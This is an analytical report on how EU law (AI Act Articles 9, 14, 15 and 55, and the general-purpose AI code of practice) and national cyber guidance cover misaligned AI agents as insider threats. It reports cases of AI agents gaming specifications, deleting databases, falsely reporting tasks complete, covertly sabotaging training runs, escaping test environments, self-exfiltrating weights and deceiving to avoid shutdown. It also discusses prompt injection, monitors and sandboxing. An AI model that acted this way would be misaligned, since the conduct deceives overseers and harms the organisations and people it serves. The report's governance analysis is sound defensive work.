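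Article 9 requires the provider to run a continuous process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. This duty applies even when there is no attacker, and Gardhouse and colleagues think it could cover agent failures that Article 15 misses. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They doubt that Article 9 adequately covers harm from emergent behaviour that the provider did not foresee.

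The experiments on misalignment make it hard for a provider to call unauthorised interference unforeseeable when researchers have published rates of it for the model behind its agent. The provider may still struggle to manage the risk, because the process relies on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. The article does not account for this possibility.

Article 9 protects people's health, safety and rights, whereas an insider threat programme mainly protects the organisation. A leak of customer records clearly falls under Article 9 because it affects the customers' right to data protection, but a leak of the company's own product designs might not.

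Human oversight, under Article 14, is the closest the Act comes to a safeguard against a disloyal system. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, monitor it, and intervene or stop it where appropriate and proportionate. This works as long as they can see what the system is doing. Nannini and colleagues cite a red-teaming study by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. An overseer who relied on those reports would have had no reason to intervene.

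Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 will have to address agents that evade oversight. A language model may have learned to do this from the many examples in its training text, or further training may have rewarded it for doing so. Such an agent might evade oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid it, so they want the constraints placed outside the model. This is the most direct recognition in the legal scholarship covered here that a system might work against its overseers. However, they infer the possibility from the article's purpose, and the article doesn't mention it. They also stop well short of treating the model as an adversary in general, and a footnote assigns systems that change their own goals without outside control to "the domain of science fiction".

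### Compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider of a high-risk AI system that falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can also demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by fulfilling the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU regulation on the security of products with digital elements, including software sold on its own. Recital 77 of the AI Act, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* also quotes, sets out this option. The duties on accuracy and robustness remain separate.

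This saves providers from proving the same thing twice, but it does little about misalignment. The Cyber Resilience Act defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident, and the draft standard adapts this definition. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, but the Act's essential requirements are narrower in purpose. According to Nannini and colleagues, they protect systems against unauthorised access, manipulation and disruption, and cannot require that an agent cause no harm to people through its normal operation.

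Other parts of the AI Act may fill this gap for high-risk agents, but most agents are not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU regime that applies before release fills it for agents outside both the AI Act's high-risk rules and general product-safety law.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Those for systems in the listed sensitive uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for these systems now begin on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they begin on 2 August 2028.

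The delay affects one of the stronger claims in the scholarship. In April, Nannini and colleagues argued that providers could not lawfully market a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways they can't trace, because they couldn't show that it still matched the version they had assessed. The paper counts an agent developing ways around human oversight as drift, so this rule would cover some misaligned agents even without an attacker. Nannini and colleagues described this as the current legal position, but after the amendments it is at most the position from December 2027.

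### The 4,000 customer records

Article 15 doesn't apply to the company whose support agent sent away 4,000 customer records, and the date is only one reason. In Nannini and colleagues' catalogue of agents, a customer service agent is high-risk only if it feeds into decisions about matters such as credit or insurance. If the company bought the agent from someone else, it is a deployer, and Article 15 binds providers. Even for a high-risk system, a deployer's relevant duties are mostly to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs.

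EU data protection law does apply. As *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* explains, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever controls personal data to protect it with technical and organisational measures that match the risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an organisation that deploys an agent remains legally responsible even though the agent acts autonomously.

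Suppose the agent also assesses customers for credit and the leak happens in 2028, so that Article 15 applies. The injected email clearly falls under paragraph 5, because an outsider exploited a vulnerability to change what the system did. The planted backdoor also falls under paragraph 5, as data or model poisoning, and the provider should have had measures to prevent, detect and resolve it. The mistyped address falls under paragraph 4, because it is an error within the system.

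The agent that sent the records to a data-cleaning service falls outside paragraph 5 unless "model flaws" covers what it did. Paragraph 4 might apply if recital 75 is read generously. Otherwise, the authorities would have to ask whether Article 9 required the provider to foresee the risk, and whether Article 14 required that someone have the chance to stop the transfer. Sending records to an outside company is practically irreversible. Nannini and colleagues think such actions call for a confirmation prompt or another real-time check if the provider's risk assessment finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

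Article 15 doesn't require the provider to find out why the model made this plan, or to correct it before selling the system to anyone else. It also doesn't require the provider to report the leak, because the Act deals with serious incidents in a separate article.

Uncertainty about the cause of an incident would matter less under Article 15 than under a rule that applies only when there is an attack. The provider must have its safeguards in place before anything goes wrong, whether or not an investigator can later determine if a prompt injection or the model's own bad plan caused the incident.

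The same safeguard may also work against several causes. Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires a provider to remove an agent's ability to take a forbidden action, because the model may ignore an instruction not to take it. The support agent needs to look up one order at a time, so its tools should let it do only that. A provider would have to consider this limit anyway, since any agent that reads email from strangers is open to prompt injection. The limit would have prevented the leak in all four versions of the story, including the two with no attacker.

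It would not prevent the agent from doing harm within its permissions. For example, an agent authorised to issue refunds can issue the wrong ones. A survey that Nannini and colleagues cite found that current defences do not stop an agent from causing harm through access it legitimately has. Paragraph 5 gives the provider a reason to look for that behaviour only if an outsider might exploit it.

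## Secure-by-design guidance and baseline AI security standards

Most AI agents fall outside Article 15, so their makers and users rely largely on advice from national cyber agencies and on voluntary technical standards. Much of this material builds on secure by design, an approach governments first promoted for ordinary software.

### What secure by design asks of a software maker

Secure by design makes the company that builds a product responsible for its security, instead of leaving each customer to add protection afterwards. WaterISAC's *CISA and UK NCSC Unveil Joint Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), a notice from the US water sector's security information centre, lists three parts of the approach: taking ownership of customers' security outcomes, practising "radical transparency and accountability", and organising the company so that secure design is a top priority.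 For example, a maker might ship a product with its safest settings switched on, publish the flaws it finds, and give a senior executive the power to delay a release.

Secure-by-design guidance doesn't limit the maker's responsibility to harm caused by outsiders. If a company sells an AI agent that leaks its customers' files, those customers have had a bad security outcome whatever the cause. But the guidance mostly settles who is responsible. The threat model determines what the maker has to plan for, and the first official baselines for AI took their threat models from research on attacks against machine learning.

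### Baselines written with attackers in mind

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023, and 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed it, according to CISA (2023). The guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems and cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) lists the main measures as threat modelling, supply chain security, protection of models and their infrastructure, and careful updating, and calls the result a "curious collection of common sense suggestions".

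The threat actors are attackers who exploit weaknesses specific to machine learning, for instance by poisoning training data or crafting inputs that make a model err. The NCSC said when it introduced the guidelines that they would help providers build systems that function as intended, stay available, and work "without revealing sensitive data to unauthorised parties".

Those three aims are integrity, availability and confidentiality, and a system can fail at any of them without an attacker. The support agent that sent 4,000 customer records to a data-cleaning service revealed sensitive data to an unauthorised party, though nobody had attacked it. So the aims of the guidelines are wider than their threat model. The text reproduced in Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) also calls cybersecurity an "essential precondition of AI system safety". That is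 sensible, since nobody can rely on a model that an intruder has altered, but it doesn't suggest that an unsafe model could itself be a security threat.

The UK government wrote its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as the starting point for an international standard. The code justifies separate rules for AI by citing data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection and differences in how AI systems manage data. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. The UK government (2025) committed to updating its own code to match ETSI's text.

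ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles. The central requirement is that developers and operators make AI systems able "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This wording covers only what the system must withstand. Attack and failure are also the two categories in Article 15 of the AI Act, and a misaligned agent fits awkwardly under both the standard and the Act.

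ETSI's list of possible adversaries is fairly broad, though it doesn't include the model itself. ETSI says developers should check that a model's outputs don't let operators or end-users reverse engineer its secrets or gain "unintended influence over the system", so even paying customers count as possible threat actors. It also says threat modelling should address data poisoning and two attacks on privacy: model inversion, where an attacker uses the model's outputs to infer sensitive facts about the training data, and membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data.

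Some of the measures would restrain a misaligned model anyway. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and someone must assess the risk of each. Operators must log what the system and its users do. But much of what would help most against a misaligned model is only recommended ("should"), not required ("shall"). These recommendations include analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour, monitoring the model's internal states and building in the means for human oversight. An operator could therefore meet the standard with complete logs that nobody reads until something goes wrong. The standard also recommends being able to restore a "known good state", which works well after an attack but doesn't help if the model was already misaligned when the operator received it.

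NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, updated in 2025 as AI 100-2e2025, defines the field's vocabulary. It assumes that the threat comes from an attacker, as the phrase "attacks and mitigations" in its subtitle suggests. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs, extract private information or bypass restrictions on its use. To counter these attacks, developers can remove poisoned data from the training set, train a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, or add statistical noise during training to prevent the recovery of individual records.

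NIST's taxonomy starts from an attacker's goals, so it doesn't cover a model that no attacker has compromised. That is a reasonable limit for a taxonomy of attacks, and NIST asked about uncompromised models separately in January 2026. The limit becomes a problem if an organisation treats the taxonomy as a complete list of AI threats. Some organisations may do so because ETSI's principle on evaluating threats refers readers to the 2023 edition, along with several other frameworks.

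### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long known that a program can do harm with its own legitimate authority. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a billing program can write to any file on a server, and a customer who has no permission to change the company's accounts ledger asks it to save a receipt under the ledger's file name. The program overwrites the ledger. The usual fix is to make the program check the customer's permissions as well as its own.

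David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, applied the idea to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by ensuring that the database never treats the typed text as a command. Many security professionals assume that prompt injection must have a similar fix.

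David C thinks this assumption is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Its developer's instructions and a stranger's email are both just text. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to prioritize instructions, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, though they can make it less likely and limit the damage. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

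On this view, the best protection is ordinary code that restricts what the system can do regardless of the model's output. David C also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. While the support agent is reading a stranger's email, it should be able to do only what that stranger could. It might look up the sender's own orders, but it couldn't export the customer database.

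### Tricked deputies and disloyal ones

A tricked deputy carries out an attacker's harmful purpose, and would have behaved properly without the attacker's message. A disloyal deputy can cause harm without any such message, because the harmful purpose or method is its own.

This difference determines which defences can work. Filters for hostile text detect nothing if the text is innocent. The rule about dropping privileges helps only while an agent is handling material from someone with few privileges. In Lynch and colleagues' experiments, the research agent secretly made sure a training run would have no effect. Its information came from its own team, so the rule would have left it with all the access the team had given it. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts, so failed tool calls can serve as an early warning. But an agent that already has the right permissions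 may succeed the first time.

Other defences, most clearly least privilege, don't depend on where the purpose came from. To estimate the damage from prompt injection, David C suggests imagining the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The same estimate works for a disloyal agent with those tools, so limiting the support agent to one order at a time helps in either case. The limit holds only if the agent can't break the controls that enforce it, which is less safe to assume when the model is good at hacking.

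Requiring a person to approve consequential actions also works against both tricked and disloyal agents, provided that the approver sees the action itself. A request to "complete the duplicate-account cleanup" sounds harmless even if the action is sending 4,000 records to an unfamiliar address. If the agent writes the description, a tricked agent may pass on the attacker's wording and a disloyal one may supply its own. The agent also must not decide when approval is necessary, because its judgement is in doubt in both cases.

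Logs mostly help after the fact. A record of the text an agent was reading may reveal that it was tricked. To expose a disloyal agent, investigators need a record of its actions that they can compare with its own account of them. In both cases, the agent should not be able to alter the log, and somebody has to read it.

### Newer guidance on AI agents

Since late 2025, official and industry guidance has begun to describe agents that misbehave with no attacker involved. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published a list of ten risks for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who helped lead the work, introduce the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Many of the risks are attacks, such as hidden prompts, poisoned memory and forged messages between agents. The tenth is "rogue agents", which Sotiropoulos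 and colleagues associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is a 2025 incident in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database.

The category also includes agents that an attacker has taken over. Microsoft summarises it as agents "drifting or being compromised", and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* as "compromised or misaligned agents". The security vendor PointGuard AI says in *OWASP ASI10* that an intrusion may start the process, but an agent counts as rogue because of how it acts afterwards.

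Defining the risk by behaviour lets a company act before it knows the cause, but it also groups together failures that need different fixes. Aikido, another security vendor, describes an agent that keeps sending out data after a single prompt injection and a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups. It lists strict governance, sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), behaviour monitoring and kill switches as mitigations, which suit both agents. After stopping them, though, the company needs to clean the first agent's memory and close the attacker's route, while the second agent needs a different goal or perhaps a different model.

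Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote the most detailed official text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It describes several risks that don't require an attacker. Under goal misalignment, it illustrates specification gaming with an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies add that some AI systems have shown strategic deception, for instance by misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down, and warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

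Yet the agencies use insider language differently, writing that a "malicious actor can exploit a compromised AI agent as an insider threat". Their passage on rogue agents also concerns compromised ones, whereas a rogue agent in OWASP's list may be misaligned. Even the agencies' worked example for behaviour risks involves a malicious employee, who asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the employee had no authority to do so. The example describes a confused deputy, but it appears in the part of the guidance that deals with misaligned agents.

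The recommendations go further than the vocabulary. Several make sense only if the agent may be untrustworthy:

- Operators should use independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against the system's logs, and flag any mismatch between its stated intentions and its behaviour.
- They should regularly test whether it can get round its monitors, filters and human reviewers.
- Agents should have no write access to logs, and any request to delete logs should wait for a person to review it.
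- People should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are.
- Developers should test specifically for specification gaming.

Other recommendations again assume an intruder. The agencies want organisations to rehearse their response to "agent compromise", and agents to prove cryptographically that they are running "expected and unmodified code". An uncompromised model with the wrong aim would pass that check. For decisions of moderate importance, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. This may catch random errors, but it is weaker protection if the agents share a model or can see each other's work, since cheating spread that way in Vaid's experiments.

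The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and assuming until standards mature that agents "may behave unexpectedly". In a shorter summary, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC asks organisations to consider what would happen if an agent "misunderstood its task, exceeded its intended scope or was manipulated", of which only manipulation requires an attacker.

That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. On 4 August, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded with a statement about "unsanctioned actions" and, in some cases, "human-like deceptive behaviour", the UK Defence Journal reported. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) quotes Whitehouse calling for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset.

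Practical advice from the NCSC followed on 20 August. It is a stopgap that formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice starts from the possibility that an agent will do something its operator didn't intend. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its warning that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits" and may interpret goals in literal or unexpected ways. The NCSC advises organisations to write down in advance which actions are out of scope and which lines the agent must never cross. It also recommends putting these limits in the agent's instructions, but adds, "do not rely on prompting alone".

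The main control is the sandbox. The NCSC wants agents always to run in one, with network access denied by default where possible, and it prefers an environment with no outside connection for especially dangerous work. Unlike a firewall, which mostly blocks outsiders, a sandbox confines the agent itself. The NCSC also warns that an agent might find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks on them. That is very close to treating the agent as a threat actor, although the explanation about literal-mindedness suggests more concern about accidental harm than deliberate harm.

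The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire quickly. Logs should be tamper-proof where possible. Operators should always be able to "pull the plug", which may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model as well as stopping its process. The NCSC also encourages organisations to make an agent's traffic easy for third parties to trace, for example by adding identifying information to its outgoing messages. This measure protects outsiders from the agent, which is rare in guidance that otherwise protects the organisation running it.

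### What is binding

None of these documents binds a company by itself. The 2023 guidelines, the agencies' guidance on agents and OWASP's list are advice, the UK code is voluntary, and NIST's taxonomy only sets out terms and methods.

ETSI's standard looks more like law because it states its requirements with "shall", but these bind only an organisation that claims to meet the standard or has promised a customer that it will. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw anything that conflicted with it, but this creates no duty for companies. The Estonian body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, whereas the draft prEN 18282 is meant to support Article 15 of the AI Act.

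Advice can still gain legal weight through other rules. In a GDPR case, for example, published guidance is useful evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. If the company that lost 4,000 records had to defend itself, a regulator could reasonably ask why an agent that read strangers' email could export the whole customer database when the NCSC had publicly warned against that arrangement.

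## The EU code for general-purpose AI: models listed among insider threats

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the agencies' guidance, because it lists AI models among the insiders that a company must guard against. The code helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are separate from Article 15's rules on high-risk systems. Its security rules are for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

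### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Under paragraph 1(d), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces, they must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The paragraph has no phrase like Article 15's "unauthorised third parties", so its wording does not limit the duty to protection against outsiders.

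However, the provider has to protect the model, so it will naturally think of thieves. The recital on this duty, on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, encourages that view. It links cybersecurity to systemic risks from "malicious use or attacks" and lists model theft, unauthorised access, unauthorised releases and circumvention of safety measures for providers to consider. It also lists accidental leakage, which needs no attacker.

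The Act covers models that act against people's wishes under systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with the risk that models make copies of themselves. Under the Act, then, misalignment is a risk for the provider to assess and manage, while cybersecurity is mostly about stopping attackers.

### Who counts as an insider

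The code mostly keeps this division but makes an exception for insider threats. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

The glossary in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive organisational resources. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and model self-exfiltration. Accidental leakage of a model also counts. The definition is close to Martin and Mercer's proposal to replace "person" with "entity", except that the drafters listed models alongside people instead of using one word for both.

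In most of the chapter, "model" means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, but the glossary defines "AI models", the term used here, to include all other models too. A small coding assistant bought from another company could therefore be an insider threat if it had access to the right systems.

The glossary defines self-exfiltration as the model itself, or an unauthorised actor, accessing or transferring weights or associated assets from their secure storage. The code therefore covers a model that copies itself out of that storage, which the draft standard for Article 15 does not.

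Measure 6.1 requires each company that signs the code to set a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its security is meant to stop. The goal must cover insider threats, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other threat actors the company expects. It must also take account of how capable the company's models are and will soon be. A goal that counted only humans as insider threats would not match the code's definition, so a signatory has less freedom to leave out an adversary than it would under NIST's guide.

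The code defines external threats much more precisely than insider threats. It describes a non-state external threat as roughly a team of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, major attack infrastructure already in place and no existing access to the target. It has no such profile for insiders, so each company decides how capable an insider threat to plan for, whether a researcher or a model.

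### What companies must do about insiders

Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including exfiltration or sabotage "carried out by models". It sets four objectives, with a measure for each.

| Objective | Listed measure | Use against a disloyal model |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights from insiders who seek work with the company | Background checks on employees and contractors | None |
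| Make staff aware of insider threats | Training in how to recognise and report them | Indirect, if the training covers models |
| Reduce the risk of self-exfiltration | Sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines | Direct |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage to training and use | Checks of training data for signs of tampering | Partial |

The definition treats people and models alike, but the measures mostly concern people. Background checks don't protect against a model. Staff training may be more useful than it seems, because a model can recruit people, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with a junior employee in one of Lynch and colleagues' runs. An employee who had learned that a model can be an insider threat might have reported it.

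Sandboxing is the one measure designed for models, and it makes self-exfiltration harder whatever the model's reasons.

The measure against sabotage is too narrow for its objective. Checking training data for tampering defends against data poisoning, but a model can sabotage a project in many other ways. The check would have exposed Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert sabotage of a training run only if the model had tampered with the data. The appendix also has no specific measure against sabotage of a model in use, although the objective covers it.

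The check can still help against models, because models now help produce training data. False labels like those from the graders in Lynch and colleagues' experiment are tampering with training data, and a company could find them by checking a sample by hand.

Other parts of the security appendix also focus on human insiders. Companies should limit the number of people with less protected access to the weights to reduce insider threats, and carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing" to test their defences against insiders. The appendix includes no equivalent test that gives a model the chance to misuse its access, though such a test would be easier to run on a model than on an employee.

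Some of the general measures would still help, because they don't depend on who or what is copying the weights. Companies must keep a register of every place where they store weights, raise an alert if weights are copied to an unmanaged device, and authorise only the software and people that need access. Limits on how much data can leave through an interface also slow down the copying of a very large file.

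The four measures in Appendix 4.4 are a minimum. Measure 6.2 requires signatories to adopt appropriate mitigations to meet the Security Goal, "including" those in the appendix, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. If sandboxes and data checks don't adequately protect a company's models from a disloyal model, the company has to do more. It must also explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, how its measures meet the goal. The requirement to meet the goal is probably the strongest basis in the code for requiring controls on what models do inside a company, but it relies on the AI Office asking for them.

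### Whether "hostile" requires intent

The code defines insider threats more narrowly than CERT or CISA does. Its definition covers only hostile operations and accidental model leakage, which leaves out most unintentional harm. "Hostile" normally suggests ill will, which would be hard to prove in a language model. If the definition required ill will, a company could argue that a model that copied its own weights was merely confused about its task.

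The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a different part of the code using the usual methods of EU legal interpretation, which consider a term's ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. The report doesn't settle what "hostile" means, but the same methods can be used to interpret that term.

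The surrounding text favours a reading that doesn't depend on the model's state of mind. The glossary lists self-exfiltration as an example of an insider threat, and the definition of self-exfiltration refers only to access to the model's weights or their transfer. One of the chapter's recitals also supports this reading, because it requires companies to interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and a model's good intentions would not make an escaped copy of it safer.

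The code lists accidental leakage as a separate item, which is a good argument against reading "hostile" to cover every harmful act, since the separate item would then be unnecessary. A hostile operation is probably best read as a course of action that works against the organisation, such as steps towards a goal the organisation didn't set, rather than a slip. Under that reading, a misaligned agent can be hostile even if it bears the organisation no ill will.

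This leaves out some agents that do damage by mistake. If an agent accidentally wipes a month of training, the code doesn't count that as an insider threat, because no weights have leaked and nothing hostile has happened. CISA would call a person who did the same thing an accidental insider. Specification gaming falls somewhere between a mistake and a hostile act. For example, Gray Swan's agent that deleted another team's file to free up space was pursuing its assigned goal, but in a way its own organisation would have rejected.

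### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6, which contains the security rules, requires companies to keep the systemic risks that could arise from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. It exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025) keeps a version of this exemption in a sample safety framework based on the code.

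The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief who can download a better model for free has little reason to steal a worse one. It also works fairly well for self-exfiltration, because an escaped copy adds little danger if anyone can already run a stronger model without safeguards. It works less well if the escaped model also takes something else, such as passwords to its developer's systems.

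The reasoning fails for sabotage. The damage a model can do inside a company depends on what it can access and whether anyone is watching it, and a better model on the internet changes neither. Similarly, a company would still check an engineer's background even if more talented engineers were available elsewhere.

The gap is limited because the exemption depends on which model needs protection. If a company uses an older, exempt model to prepare training data for a newer one that isn't exempt, it must still protect the newer model from insider threats, which can include the older model. The rule is weakest for a company whose models all trail the best downloadable one, because it need not set a Security Goal for any of them, however much access they have to its systems. As downloadable models improve, more models will become exempt while companies are still using them.

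A company's security duties for a model end when it publishes the model's weights. The weights can no longer be stolen, but the company may keep running the same model internally with the same access as before.

The exemption also includes no method for comparing a model that is better at some things and worse at others. A model might be poor at biology but very good at navigating a computer network, the ability that matters most in an insider.

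### Loss of control as a separate risk

The code's safety rules still apply to an exempt model, and they cover most of what alignment researchers worry about. Every signatory must consider four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources of this risk.

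For each of these risks, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its tests must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the chance that the model deceives the testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly. Article 9's risk process for high-risk systems doesn't address such deception. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add mitigations, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

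Self-exfiltration, by contrast, is mainly a security matter, although a model that copied itself to an outside server and ignored orders to shut down would be both a security and a safety matter. On the security side, a company must apply each listed measure or an alternative that achieves the same objective. The safety side has one general duty to implement appropriate mitigations, followed by examples such as monitoring the model's outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and defending against its ability to subvert other safeguards. A company therefore has fairly definite instructions for a model that might copy its own weights, but more room to decide what is appropriate for one that might blackmail an executive or leak a report.

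The code also requires safety mitigations to be robust under "adversarial pressure". Its two examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which people remove a model's safeguards by clever prompting or further training. The obvious adversary is again a person, even though one of the example mitigations is meant to withstand the model.

The drafters deliberately kept the vocabulary of the two fields apart. The glossary notes that people often use "systemic risk modelling" interchangeably with "threat modelling", and that the chapter avoids the second term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. This prevents some confusion, but it also makes it easier for a company to have a safety team that writes scenarios about models that act against the company and a security team that writes threat models about spies, with neither team responsible for the permissions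 of the AI agents the company already uses.

There is still a reasonable case for dividing security from safety, because security measures can confine a misaligned model but can't correct it or determine whether it is fit for release. The safety process does both, and it requires the company to consider propensities such as "misalignment with human intent" and collusion with other models. But it covers only systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely, so ordinary misuse of access by one agent in one office will rarely qualify.

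### Five days to report a breach

Measure 9.3 makes less of a distinction between someone stealing a model and the model itself acting against the company. If a company's model led to a serious cybersecurity breach, directly or indirectly, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. The measure explicitly covers both cyberattacks and self-exfiltration. The company must report even without proof if it suspects that a causal link is reasonably likely.

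Other deadlines depend on the harm. The company has two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days if it led to a death, and 15 days if it led to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The root cause analysis can come later, which suits incidents in which nobody yet knows whether the model was hijacked, poisoned or acting on an aim of its own. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It then has 60 days to submit a final report, which includes the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. Under the chapter's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.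 OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026).

### Who has signed, and what they have published

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that other parts of the code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and reports that Meta refused to sign.

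The chapter applies only to companies that make models with systemic risk, and many signatories may not make any. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

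Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with Article 55, but they can show compliance in other ways, and the article doesn't require them to count models as insiders. Signatories benefit because the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, though the Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The duties in Article 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

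Companies often let their own staff use a model before the public can, so it matters whether the rules cover unreleased models. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may apply even to models a company never releases.

Signatories don't have to publish their Security Goals. They give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public documents are therefore imperfect evidence of how the companies treat models internally.

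OpenAI (2026) published its summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. The entry on insider threats covers screening and training for employees and contractors, monitoring for anomalous activity, and running models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. These are roughly the measures in Appendix 4.4, without the check for tampered training data. The entry doesn't describe models as possible insiders, so a reader who didn't know the code might think the sandboxes guard against human misuse.

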